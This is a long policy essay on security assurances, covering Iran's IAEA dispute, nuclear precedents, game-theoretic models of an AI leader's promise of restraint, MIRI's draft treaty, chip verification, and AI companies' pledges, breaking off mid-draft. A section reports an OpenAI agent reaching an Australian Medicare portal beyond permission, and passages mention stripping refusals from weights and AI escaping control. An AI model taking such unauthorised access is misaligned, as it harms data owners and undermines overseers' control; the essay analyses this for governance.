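The European governments concentrate on access. On 19 November Britain, France and Germany joined the United States in accusing Iran of "stonewalling" the IAEA. They said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out of the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In the previous quarter, the IAEA had inspected only the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr. In September its board had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

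*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026) reports that Iran's envoy to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring confused cause and effect and punished the victim. Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi ruled out inspections of the damaged plants until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Iran has a legal duty to admit inspectors and cannot suspend it because of an attack. But its fear is reasonable, since an attacker could use a precise account of the uranium to choose targets. The refusal is therefore weak evidence about whether Iran is building a bomb, because a government with no bomb to hide might also refuse for fear of the next air strike.

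Grossi's report of 13 November encouraged "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Such measures would be a start, but they would work better if the United States and Israel suspended attacks while inspectors were at work and for some time after they reported. Neither country has publicly offered to do so in connection with his proposal.

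### What outsiders can check about the guarantor

A recipient can ask for actions it can observe, since nobody can inspect a guarantor's intentions. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons from around the world, and his administration soon decided to remove its nuclear bombs from South Korea as well. The United States had about 100 nuclear weapons there, down from a peak of about 950 in the 1960s. On 18 December President Roh Tae-woo declared that there were no nuclear weapons in South Korea.

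North Korea had long demanded this withdrawal, and six weeks after Roh's statement it signed the safeguards agreement it had put off since joining the NPT in 1985. The timing suggests that withdrawing the weapons could achieve what declarations had not, though North Korea had also just lost its Soviet patron, and the United States and South Korea had cancelled their large annual military exercise. Bush had ordered the withdrawal mainly to persuade Moscow to withdraw its own tactical weapons.

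Even this withdrawal was only partly verifiable. The United States had a policy of neither confirming nor denying where it kept nuclear weapons, so Roh publicly confirmed the withdrawal instead. The two Koreas agreed in principle to inspect each other's sites but never settled the rules. North Korea could have learned a good deal by inspecting the empty storage sites, but it could not have confirmed that it was safe, because American submarines and long-range bombers could still reach it.

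The 2026 memorandum contained several steps that Iran could check without inspectors. The United States was to end its blockade within 30 days, issue oil waivers, release frozen funds and send no additional forces to the region. Iran could count the ships leaving its ports, sell oil, try to spend the money and watch American deployments on commercial satellite images. But such steps give little protection when the guarantor can quickly reverse them, as happened with the blockade and the waivers. Washington cancelled the waiver after about three weeks and restored the blockade a week later. Withdrawing American forces from Iran's vicinity would have taken longer to undo, but only a final deal would have required it, within 30 days.

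A recipient should compare how long the guarantor would need to reverse a step with how long the recipient would need to prepare for an attack. If the guarantor closes a base and removes its fuel and munitions, the recipient might have weeks of warning. If the guarantor sends an aircraft carrier home, the recipient has less warning, since the ship can turn round.

The guarantor could also deposit money with a third party, which would pay it to the recipient if the guarantor attacked, unless an agreed body voted within 30 days to stop the payment. This would be a snapback against the guarantor. The recipient could check the balance at any time, but the money would have to be held where the guarantor could not intimidate the bank, which was not true of the Qatari accounts of 2023. The deposit would also have to be very large to deter an attack. By November 2026 the Pentagon put its spending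 on the Iran war at $48.3 billion, and Trump was still saying he would do it again.

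## Promises by a state not to use advanced AI against others

The nuclear powers had built their weapons before they promised not to use them. A state that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) may have to make its promise earlier, before anyone knows whether AI can become such a weapon. Several American companies aim to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that if one of these companies succeeds well before anyone abroad, other governments may fear that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its preferred outcome on everyone else and keep that position. A government that expects to lose its independence might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

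The leader therefore has a selfish reason to reassure its rivals. It would promise never to "trample" another state, Patell and Guest's term for using such an advantage to threaten that state's survival. This promise is narrower than most negative security assurances. The leader could still develop the AI and use it to spy on rivals or ruin their exports.

### Doubts about a decisive advantage

Nobody has shown that AI could give a state this much power. Patell and Guest point out that the leading state would have to keep the damage from retaliation below a disastrous level, which depends on several demanding technical conditions. Against a nuclear-armed rival, it would presumably have to destroy or intercept almost every warhead.

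In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Mazarr doubts that the advantage would arrive all at once. He expects very capable AI to emerge through many small steps and to advance faster in some fields than in others. Discoveries would still need testing, and factories would need time to make new weapons. If he is right, there will be no single moment when one country can dominate the rest.

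But a rival acts on what it believes. Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, though he sees little sign so far that Washington or Beijing expects a sudden reversal. The fact that private companies are doing the work might not reassure a rival either. A study that Patell and Guest quote found that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

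### A model of the leader's promise

Patell and Guest examine the promise with a signalling game based on the work of Fearon and Powell. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The game has three moves:

1. The leader sends a signal of restraint of size m.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. War costs each side c.
3. If there is no war, the leader obtains a decisive advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Domination is worth V_D to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. It costs the rival V_B, which is more than c.

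With a tying-hands signal, the leader loses m only if it exploits its advantage. An aggressive leader then gets V_D − m from domination and zero from holding back, so it holds back only if m is at least V_D. If m is that large, the rival is safe with either type of leader and has no reason to attack. If m is smaller, an aggressive leader can make the same pledge as a restrained one, wait until it has the advantage, and then break the pledge.

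Such a pledge restrains the leader but doesn't show whether it is aggressive, because an aggressive leader also gains by pledging. Patell and Guest find an exception when an aggressive leader fears that the rival might catch up if it leaves its advantage unused. If it fears this at least as much as war, and m is at least V_D + c, it would rather fight immediately than pledge, so only a restrained leader would pledge. Few governments are likely to meet these conditions.

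Sunk costs are less effective, since the leader bears them whatever it does later. Suppose, with invented figures, that either type of leader would lose 10 from a war and that an aggressive one would gain 50 from domination. A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would accept up to 60, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance to dominate. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive leader would deter the restrained one first, so the rival learns nothing from seeing a leader accept it. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Scrapping weapons could still help, but only by making domination harder.

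Reducible costs look better, provided the leader can recover them only by keeping its promise. As with tying hands, m must be at least V_D, but the penalty does not depend on voters or foreign governments being angry enough to punish a breach.

Two problems remain even with a well-chosen signal. One, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that the advantage gained from AI may make the penalty look small. A sum that would hurt the United States today might be trivial after years of AI-driven growth, and a state that dominates all others need not worry much about sanctions. The damage to its reputation would still matter, but probably not enough to deter it.

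The other is the type shift problem, in which a restrained leader may become aggressive. Elections replace presidents, and the prospect of unlimited power could change the one in office. In the model, if a restrained leader turns aggressive with probability p and then exploits the advantage, the rival will wait only if p is at most c/V_B. With a war cost of 10 and a loss of 100 from domination, the rival will attack if the risk is above 10 per cent. This formula fits best when the rival relies on the leader's character. A penalty of at least V_D would also restrain an aggressive successor, unless the successor expected to gain more than m.

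### Why a partial assurance can be enough

In the model, the leader is certain to obtain its advantage. Patell and Guest think real governments would be much less sure, and this makes the task easier.

In an invented example, a rival sees a 30 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the leader would get it if so, and an 80 per cent chance that the leader would then misuse it, causing the rival a loss of 100. The rival's expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 12, so it attacks if its loss from a preventive war would be 10. If the leader's assurances lower the feared chance of misuse to 50 per cent, the expected loss from waiting falls to 7.5 and the rival waits, even though it still thinks the leader is as likely as not to break its word.

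The assurance must become stronger as the rival grows more certain about the technology. With costs unchanged, the table shows the highest chance of misuse at which the rival would still wait.

| Chance that the advantage is possible | Chance that the leader gets it | Highest chance of misuse the rival would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 67% |
| 60% | 80% | 21% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

A promise that satisfies a rival now may fail in a few years because AI has improved, even if the leader's conduct has not changed. But the promise may not have to last forever, since a rival that expects to catch up needs protection only until it does.

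Efforts to reassure a rival can also alarm it. New rules for secret AI weapons programmes, for example, might suggest that such weapons are close. If the assurances that cut the feared chance of misuse to 50 per cent also led the rival to put the chance that the advantage is possible at 50 per cent instead of 30, its expected loss would be 12.5 and it would attack after all. Patell and Guest recognise this danger but think the benefits probably outweigh it, because a new rule is weak evidence of a decisive weapon.

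The example also assumes that war would stop the leader. If an attack had only a 50% chance of doing so, the rival's expected loss from attacking would be 10 plus half of the original 12, or 16. The rival would then do better to wait even without an assurance.

### Devices for making the promise credible

Patell and Guest review a range of measures, from speeches to weapons that do not yet exist. Diplomacy is the easiest to carry out and the easiest to fake, though regular talks would at least give a rival new evidence as governments change. The more ambitious measures are all meant to make breaking the promise either impossible or more damaging for the state that made it.

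A model specification is a developer's document describing how its AI should behave. The United States could get American developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into these documents, so that their systems would refuse to help destroy a foreign state. The main weakness is technical, because training does not reliably produce the intended behaviour and users often get systems to do what developers tried to prevent. Anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can cheaply remove its refusals. A rival state would need to know that nobody had altered the model since the rival's inspectors last checked it, and that there was no second model in a secret data centre. A specification is still useful as a public commitment if the government has to announce any change to it.

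Limits built into hardware would be harder to remove. Researchers have proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms on AI chips that could prevent the chips from being used to produce systems with especially threatening abilities. The designers say these might take several years to develop. Even then, an AI that could not plan a cyberattack might make discoveries in physics or chemistry that engineers could turn into weapons. Blocking all research with military uses would deprive the leader of much of what it wants from AI. The limits would also have to cover any successor that the AI helped to build.

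The United States could offer a forfeit by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Money on deposit has to go back to the leader eventually, and the leader is then free to attack, but chips could stay abroad indefinitely. Making the forfeit large enough would be difficult. A leader with a decisive system at home might not miss the chips, or might recover them by force. The host could destroy them as soon as an attack began, but it would be defying the strongest state in the world, and Qatar gave way over Iran's money under much less pressure.

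Weapons that can only defend, which the engineer Eric Drexler called "active shields" in 1987, would fire only after detecting an enemy attack. They would have to identify the attacker correctly, even though the owner might stage an attack to unlock them and the rival might disguise a real one to keep them locked. A missile that switches itself off over a rival's territory is simpler, since it only has to detect its own location. The main weakness of such a promise is that it covers only the weapons with locks. Restricted weapons would have to make up a large share of the arsenal, and the rival would have to check that the owner was not building unrestricted replacements. Nuclear weapons already have electronic locks, but these stop officers from acting without orders and do not restrain the government.

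An automatic penalty would disable something valuable to the leading state if it struck first. Patell and Guest describe a switch that cuts the power to military data centres when sensors detect an American attack. They compare this to the snapback of sanctions on Iran, although there governments decided whether to complain. A false alarm could disarm the leading state, and an enemy might cause one deliberately. The leading state would therefore want an override, which it could use to escape the penalty. It could also train new systems outside the scheme.

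Legislative control of force needs no new technology. American presidents have often ordered limited attacks without asking Congress, and under the War Powers Resolution they report within 48 hours and must end hostilities within 60 days. Congress could require consultation before any first strike. It could also tighten the rules on covert action, which now let a president inform only eight senior members of Congress in exceptional cases. These laws would need careful wording, because an attack by AI might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. A 2014 bill, for example, covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that last more than a week. A larger weakness is that Congress and the voters might approve of the attack.

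Patell and Guest think no single measure is enough but hope that several together could reassure a rival. That is plausible before the leading state gains its advantage, while legislators and foreign hosts can still obstruct that state. Afterwards, many of the measures could fail together, because a state strong enough to overwhelm its rival could probably also retake its chips and build weapons without locks. Patell and Guest also think it very unlikely that the United States would now accept the forfeits, restricted weapons or automatic penalties, and they are not sure that it should.

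### Sabotage, restraint and resilience

Some strategists would rely on threats. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each great power would disable any rival project that threatened to give one country control of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The methods would range from covertly interfering with training to attacking data centres. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since written that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them, which is the trust Patell and Guest want to build.

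Mazarr doubts that the threat would work. Neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, or know when the other had come close enough to justify a war. Each would watch the other with near-paranoia, and a misreading could start a conflict. The plan also faces Pauly's assurance dilemma, because a rival that sees a state preparing to sabotage its data centres will find it harder to believe that stopping would keep them safe.

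*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) helps to explain the appeal of sabotage by modelling the United States and China in a single round in which each can cooperate or sabotage the other. Cooperation would bring the highest growth, but both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as AI that escapes control or spreads to others. On this account, shared fear of the technology may restrain states more than promises about its use.

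Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Unlike the assurance Patell and Guest discuss, which protects countries that fear advanced AI, this one protects the country building it. He would add restraint in the use of new AI capabilities, so that rivals do not expect to be subjugated. He concedes that there is too little trust for promises to be enough, and relies mainly on resilience: protecting infrastructure, dispersing AI facilities and preserving the ability to retaliate.

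Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. Their strategy, written for RAND, would strengthen the American AI industry against attack and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, without restricting the pace of AI development. In terms of the model, if a rival can survive an attack, it has less to lose and an aggressive leader has less to gain, so a weaker promise is enough.

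The benefit of resilience depends on which state becomes resilient. China would be safer if its forces and power grid could withstand an AI-enabled attack. American resilience does not help China in the same way and might worry it, because a leading state that can absorb retaliation is closer to a decisive advantage. Hiding and dispersing AI facilities would also make it harder for outsiders to verify any limits on them.

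### What MIRI's draft offers a compliant state

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to prevent anyone from gaining such an advantage, because it expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training any AI with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations of AI training, and would place training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Several models had already passed the upper limit by 2025. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000, would have to be in a monitored facility.

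In return for complying, a party could go on using AI chips under supervision and could buy more from other members with a presumption of approval, while states outside the agreement could not. It would also know that its rivals were under the same limits. If another party accused it of cheating, it would have five days to explain itself before the case went to an Executive Council.

The draft does not include a general negative security assurance. MIRI's *Summary* of the fifteen articles mentions no promise to refrain from attacking a compliant party, or from using permitted AI against it. The nearest thing is a suggestion that, in the first stage of negotiations, the United States and China renounce the first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and election systems. This pledge would help, but it covers only one kind of attack, and governments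 often struggle to prove who carried out a cyberattack.

Article XII, on "protective actions", allows any party to use force against a state, member or not, if there is credible evidence that the state is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement or is about to. The article mentions cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. Force must be necessary, proportionate and, outside emergencies, a last resort. The attacker must state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and may not use the operation to take territory or change a regime. Other parties agree not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements.

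These limits are more precise than anything in the nuclear declarations, but the attacker judges the evidence first, and the Executive Council reviews the attack only afterwards. The council's initial members would be the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a 15-member council that decides most matters by majority. A small state would be safer under that arrangement, although the United States and China would probably like it less. The same version presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, which is harsh on a laboratory that exceeds them by mistake.

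Scher and colleagues defend the explicit clause on force because they think that deterrence is essential to the agreement, that states would act in self-defence regardless of its terms, and that written limits make abuse less likely. They have a point, since many agreements leave the possibility of force unstated. But they cite as a precedent the June 2025 strikes on Iran, which Israel began one day after the IAEA board's finding. A government deciding whether to join would want to know that it would get its five days.

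Leaving would be much harder than leaving the NPT. A party would have to give twelve months' notice and use that time to surrender or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It could still face attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues want to prevent a country from building up its industry inside the agreement and then withdrawing, as North Korea did with the NPT. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such strict terms make cheating more likely, because governments may change their minds quickly about AI and see no acceptable way out. The paper also warns that the parties may struggle to agree on when it is safe to lift the restrictions, because progress in safety research is hard to measure.

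### Verification at the end of 2026

By late 2026, researchers had described in detail how inspectors could check compliance with limits on AI development, but rival powers had made no agreement that could be used to test these methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides verification into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones.

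They think monitoring known chips is manageable. Inspectors could live on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the power cut. New chips are also fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML builds all of the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors.

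Hidden chips are the weak point in verification. Epoch AI, a research organisation, located the facilities that house about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and traced 15.7 million of the chips to specific companies. It looked only for large sites, so a determined search by intelligence agencies would find more. But satellites reliably detect only data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s, and MIRI's draft would require parties to declare clusters about one six-hundredth of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten assess what is technically possible and leave aside legal, commercial and political obstacles, so their assessment is more hopeful than a forecast of what governments would allow.

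Better software makes the search harder every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds annually. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and would no longer be supervised under the draft's present thresholds. MIRI would therefore also restrict research, which is even harder to observe than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods, including automated reviews of code, whistleblowers and sting operations.

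Some tools may be tested sooner through American export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes, among other things, locating a chip by timing its replies to trusted servers in known places. Such checks detect violations but cannot enforce the rules by themselves. They also would not show whether a chip's owner meant to use it against another country.

Scher and colleagues say that verifying that nobody is training a new AI is far easier than verifying that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would look mostly for forbidden training. A leading state that kept its powerful AI and promised to use it well would be asking its rivals to accept the harder form of verification.

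### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The comparison with nuclear inspections works best for equipment. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a small number of complex plants, and inspectors can count them, seal them and watch them on camera. The comparison also holds for the political limits on inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the IAEA works with the consent of its members and cannot enforce compliance alone, and an AI inspectorate would be in the same position.

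Inspectors would find it harder to identify a dangerous AI system than a banned missile. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they could tell one type of missile from another by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that there is no comparable test for a dangerous AI system. Researchers are trying to read a model's abilities and goals from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept. A model is also easier to alter than a warhead, since a few changes to its weights can turn it from cautious to compliant.

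The rivals that Patell and Guest have most in mind also differ from most recipients of nuclear assurances because they could start a ruinous war. China and Russia have nuclear arsenals, so they can retaliate unless AI takes that ability away, and the United States has a strong motive to reassure them. A small country without such weapons may have just as much to fear from a dominant AI power, but it cannot threaten a preventive war. The argument in *Demonstrating Restraint* implies that the leader has much less reason to promise such a country anything.

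## What an AI developer could promise an outside party

A small country that cannot threaten the leading AI power with war may still get a promise from one of that power's developers, the companies that build frontier AI systems. The recipient could be a foreign government, a rival developer or some other body that the company does not control and that has no comparable system. In return, a government might agree to rent the developer's models and not to train a frontier model of its own, and inspectors could check its compliance. The bargain resembles the nuclear ones, except that the guarantor is a private company subject to the laws of its own state.

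### What a company can control

A developer could promise not to break into or damage the counterparty's computer systems, and not to help anyone else do so. It could also promise not to suddenly cut off service to the counterparty, and to report any incident in which its AI affects the counterparty.

The promise not to cut off service addresses a fear that the Budapest Memorandum also covered, that a stronger party will use economic dependence to coerce a weaker one. This promise is the easiest to check, because a ministry that loses its AI tools notices at once. A cyberattack may stay hidden for months, and the victim may never learn who carried it out. A missing incident report is even harder to notice, because the counterparty has to learn of the incident some other way.

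The promise not to help others depends on what customers do with the developer's models. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider it difficult to monitor every copy of a deployed model, because the monitors first have to know where all the copies are. One approach they find promising is to use strong security to keep the model's weights inside a data centre and to watch that data centre closely. A company that runs its models only on its own servers could therefore promise more than one that publishes its weights for anyone to download.

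A rival developer would also want a promise that nobody will steal or sabotage its models. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the related suggestion that developers under a common, credible safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights.

Even a sincere company cannot promise that its owners or structure will stay the same. In an essay on planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI described a charter clause about assisting other organisations and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways to align its incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the restructured company also removed the word "safely" from its mission. A mission statement binds a company very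 loosely, but a foreign government that had relied on the old structure would have had no say in the new one.

### Pledges to nobody in particular

Technology companies have made several promises of restraint, mostly to the public at large. No particular outsider can demand that the company keep them.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. A rival could claim this large concession only if OpenAI agreed that the rival was safety-conscious, had the right values and was close enough to success. Competing laboratories are unlikely to agree on any of these points.

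It is unclear whether the clause still applies. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which set out OpenAI's current principles in April, omits it. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside, but the charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June. A rival would face the same uncertainty as a state comparing France's 1995 declaration with a later president's speech. Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change, which gives outsiders an explanation but no right to advance notice. The Decoder reads the same passage as reserving the right to change course.

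The promise closest to a negative assurance is in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which 34 companies launched in 2018. They promised not to help governments launch cyberattacks against "innocent citizens and enterprises from anywhere". The Accord's *Signing pledge to fight cyberattacks, 34 leading companies promise equal protection* lists this promise under the heading "No offense".

The wording leaves large gaps. The undertaking covers only help to governments, so a company that attacked someone itself, or helped a private client do so, would not break it. It protects citizens and enterprises, which may not include a foreign ministry. Because they must be "innocent", a signatory can decide that a target deserved the attack. A separate undertaking on defence covers government customers, but the companies promise only to "strive" to protect them. The signatories agreed to report publicly on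 their progress, but they named no body to judge complaints and set no procedure for leaving.

In 2018, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons. The promise covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", according to an archived page quoted in Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry*. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that Google removed the promise in February 2025, along with one about surveillance.

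Google's *Responsible AI* attributes the revision to a global competition for leadership in AI, which the company thought democracies should win, and to the need to support national security. Google now judges whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks, and promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Outsiders can check a flat prohibition much more easily than a balance the company strikes in private, though Google may be right that its old rule would have kept it out of legitimate defence work. Two weeks later, Senator Markey's office (2025) published a letter asking Google to explain itself and to say whether it was developing weapons. A US senator could only ask questions afterwards, and a foreign government would have had even less influence.

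### Pledges that depend on competitors

The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy, in 2023, included a promise that was hard to keep. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer quotes the original text, in which the company said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

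This commitment constrained Anthropic, but the company dropped it in February 2026 when it judged the drawbacks of keeping it too great. It argued that the total risk depends on all developers, and that if one paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry and "cannot commit to following" alone. Semafor reported that a board member contrasted this more flexible approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

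Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, and a pause by one laboratory might well have achieved little. Critics reply that competitors existed in 2023 too, so the company could have written the condition into the promise from the start. This criticism matters more to an outside party than whether the new policy is better, because a recipient that took the promise as unconditional learned of the condition only when the company acted on it.

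The new policy also commits Anthropic to follow the industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This condition suits an agreement between rivals that can check on each other. It is a poor fit for a promise to a foreign government, which could keep its side of the bargain and still lose the benefit because a third company cheated.

Anthropic (2026) lists each version of the policy with its date and marks the changes in most of them. Anthropic then revised the policy three times by the end of May. One revision made explicit that the company may pause whenever it sees fit, without obliging it to do so. Another gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. The record helps a counterparty, but a small edit can matter a great deal, as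 when Anthropic amended a footnote in May 2025 so that one of its security standards no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

Companies have since looked for ways to slow down together. Fortune (2026) reported in July on a letter whose signatories wanted Washington to support an international effort to build tools for "pacing" AI. They were not yet asking any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that the companies wanted the option to slow down later, with a third party's support.

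On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a developer. The commitment did not depend on what competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators could see far more than an outsider who tests a finished product. Whether they could help a foreign government depends on who appoints them, whether the company can remove them, and whether they may report what they find to anyone abroad. Neither announcement was a contract that a foreign government could enforce.

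### Microsoft's promise to Europe

In April 2025 Microsoft promised that if any government ordered it to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest" the order, in court if necessary. It also promised to write this commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, so that it would legally bind the parent company and all its subsidiaries.

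Microsoft also planned for losing in court. It would store copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them if a court required it to stop providing its services. Fortune quotes its president, Brad Smith, as saying these arrangements would take effect "if we ever find ourselves losing". An independent auditor would check the company's commitments, and a board of European nationals would oversee its European data centres.

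The table compares these five written pledges.

| Pledge | Who could invoke it | What it depends on | How the company can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter clause, 2018 | A rival, but only after a separate agreement | OpenAI's view of the rival's values, safety and progress | No stated procedure; the 2026 principles omit it |
| Cybersecurity Tech Accord, 2018 | Nobody named | Whether the victims count as "innocent" | No stated procedure |
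| Google's weapons pledge, 2018 | Nobody named | Google's view of a technology's main purpose | Google deleted it in 2025 |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 | Nobody outside the company | Anthropic's assessment of its own models and safeguards | Anthropic replaced it in 2026 |
| Microsoft's court promise, 2025 | European governments and the Commission, through their contracts | An order to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe | As the contracts provide |

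Microsoft's promise is the only one that gives an outside government something to enforce. It is also the easiest to keep, because Microsoft earns money from the service it promises to continue. Pausing development or refusing military work would cost a developer revenue, and the companies that made such promises have since revised them.

### When a government overrides the company

A company cannot promise to disobey the law. The American Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to prioritise government contracts, and China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. A developer in either country could make a sincere promise to a foreign government, and its own government could then order it to break that promise.

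Contracts offer limited protection. In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court. The order's prohibitions, as published by GovInfo, apply "notwithstanding any contract entered into" beforehand, unless a statute or an official licence provides otherwise. An American company could not have cited an earlier promise of service to justify continuing to serve someone under the sanctions.

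flyingpenguin's commentary *The Empty Promise Microsoft Made to EU Customers* applies this to Microsoft. After the order named the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, his Microsoft email stopped working, though Microsoft denies having cut him off. The court later moved to other software. The commentary argues that Microsoft promised to fight a shutdown of service to the whole continent, which has never happened, but did not address the loss of service to a single customer, as Khan experienced. It also objects that the promise does not cover American warrants for data, citing 115 in six months for content stored outside the United States.

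The first objection is a good one, because an order against one official or agency is not obviously an order to suspend "cloud operations in Europe", and Microsoft could obey it without breaking its promise. The second is less fair, because Microsoft has separately committed to challenge demands for European public-sector data where it has a legal basis, and to compensate customers if it discloses their data in violation of EU law. Neither commitment ensures that the company will win in court. The Swiss copies of the code may be worth more to Europe than the promise to sue, although a partner would still need staff and equipment to run a large cloud service with them.

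A government can also put pressure on a company without a legal order. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to allow the Trump administration unrestricted military use of its AI. Desmarais reports that the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its Claude models, while OpenAI signed an agreement with the Department of War on 28 February. Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can keep to a restriction even when the government penalises it for doing so. But a foreign government that feared American military AI was probably no safer, because another developer took the work. A promise of this kind protects the counterparty only if every developer with a comparable system makes it, or if it concerns something only that developer can do.

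### The Medicare incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out computer tasks on its own, gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was told in September.

A developer's promise has to cover what its systems do as well as what its managers decide. If OpenAI had earlier promised Australia never to attack its computer systems, the company could have claimed that it kept the promise because it had ordered no attack. That would have been little use to Australia, which wants to keep intruders out of its health records whatever their makers intended. Nuclear assurances rarely raise this problem, because a warhead does not choose its own target.

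That calls for a duty to keep a system under test from reaching outside networks without permission. This can be hard, because an agent is useful largely for what it can do on other people's websites. The developer also needs records good enough to reveal an escape. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems. The plan is ambitious, but a company with poor logs could fail to report an incident because it never noticed it.

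The delay until September also shows why the counterparty needs a fixed deadline for notice. A ministry that learns of an intrusion within days can close the gap and preserve evidence. Three months later, it may be unable to determine what the intruder saw. A developer will want to investigate before it admits anything, so the deadline should apply to a first warning, with a full account to follow. Finally, the victim needs a remedy that does not require proof that anyone at the company was at fault.

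### A model commitment

The draft below is an illustration. No developer has offered these terms, and the figures are invented. The counterparty is a government that agrees not to train a frontier model.

1. The developer will not enter, disrupt or damage the counterparty's computer systems without permission, and will not knowingly help anyone else to do so, including its own government.
2. The developer answers for every system that it or an affiliate runs, whether or not anyone intended the system's actions. It will keep systems under test away from outside networks except for sites on an agreed list, and will keep complete logs for two years.
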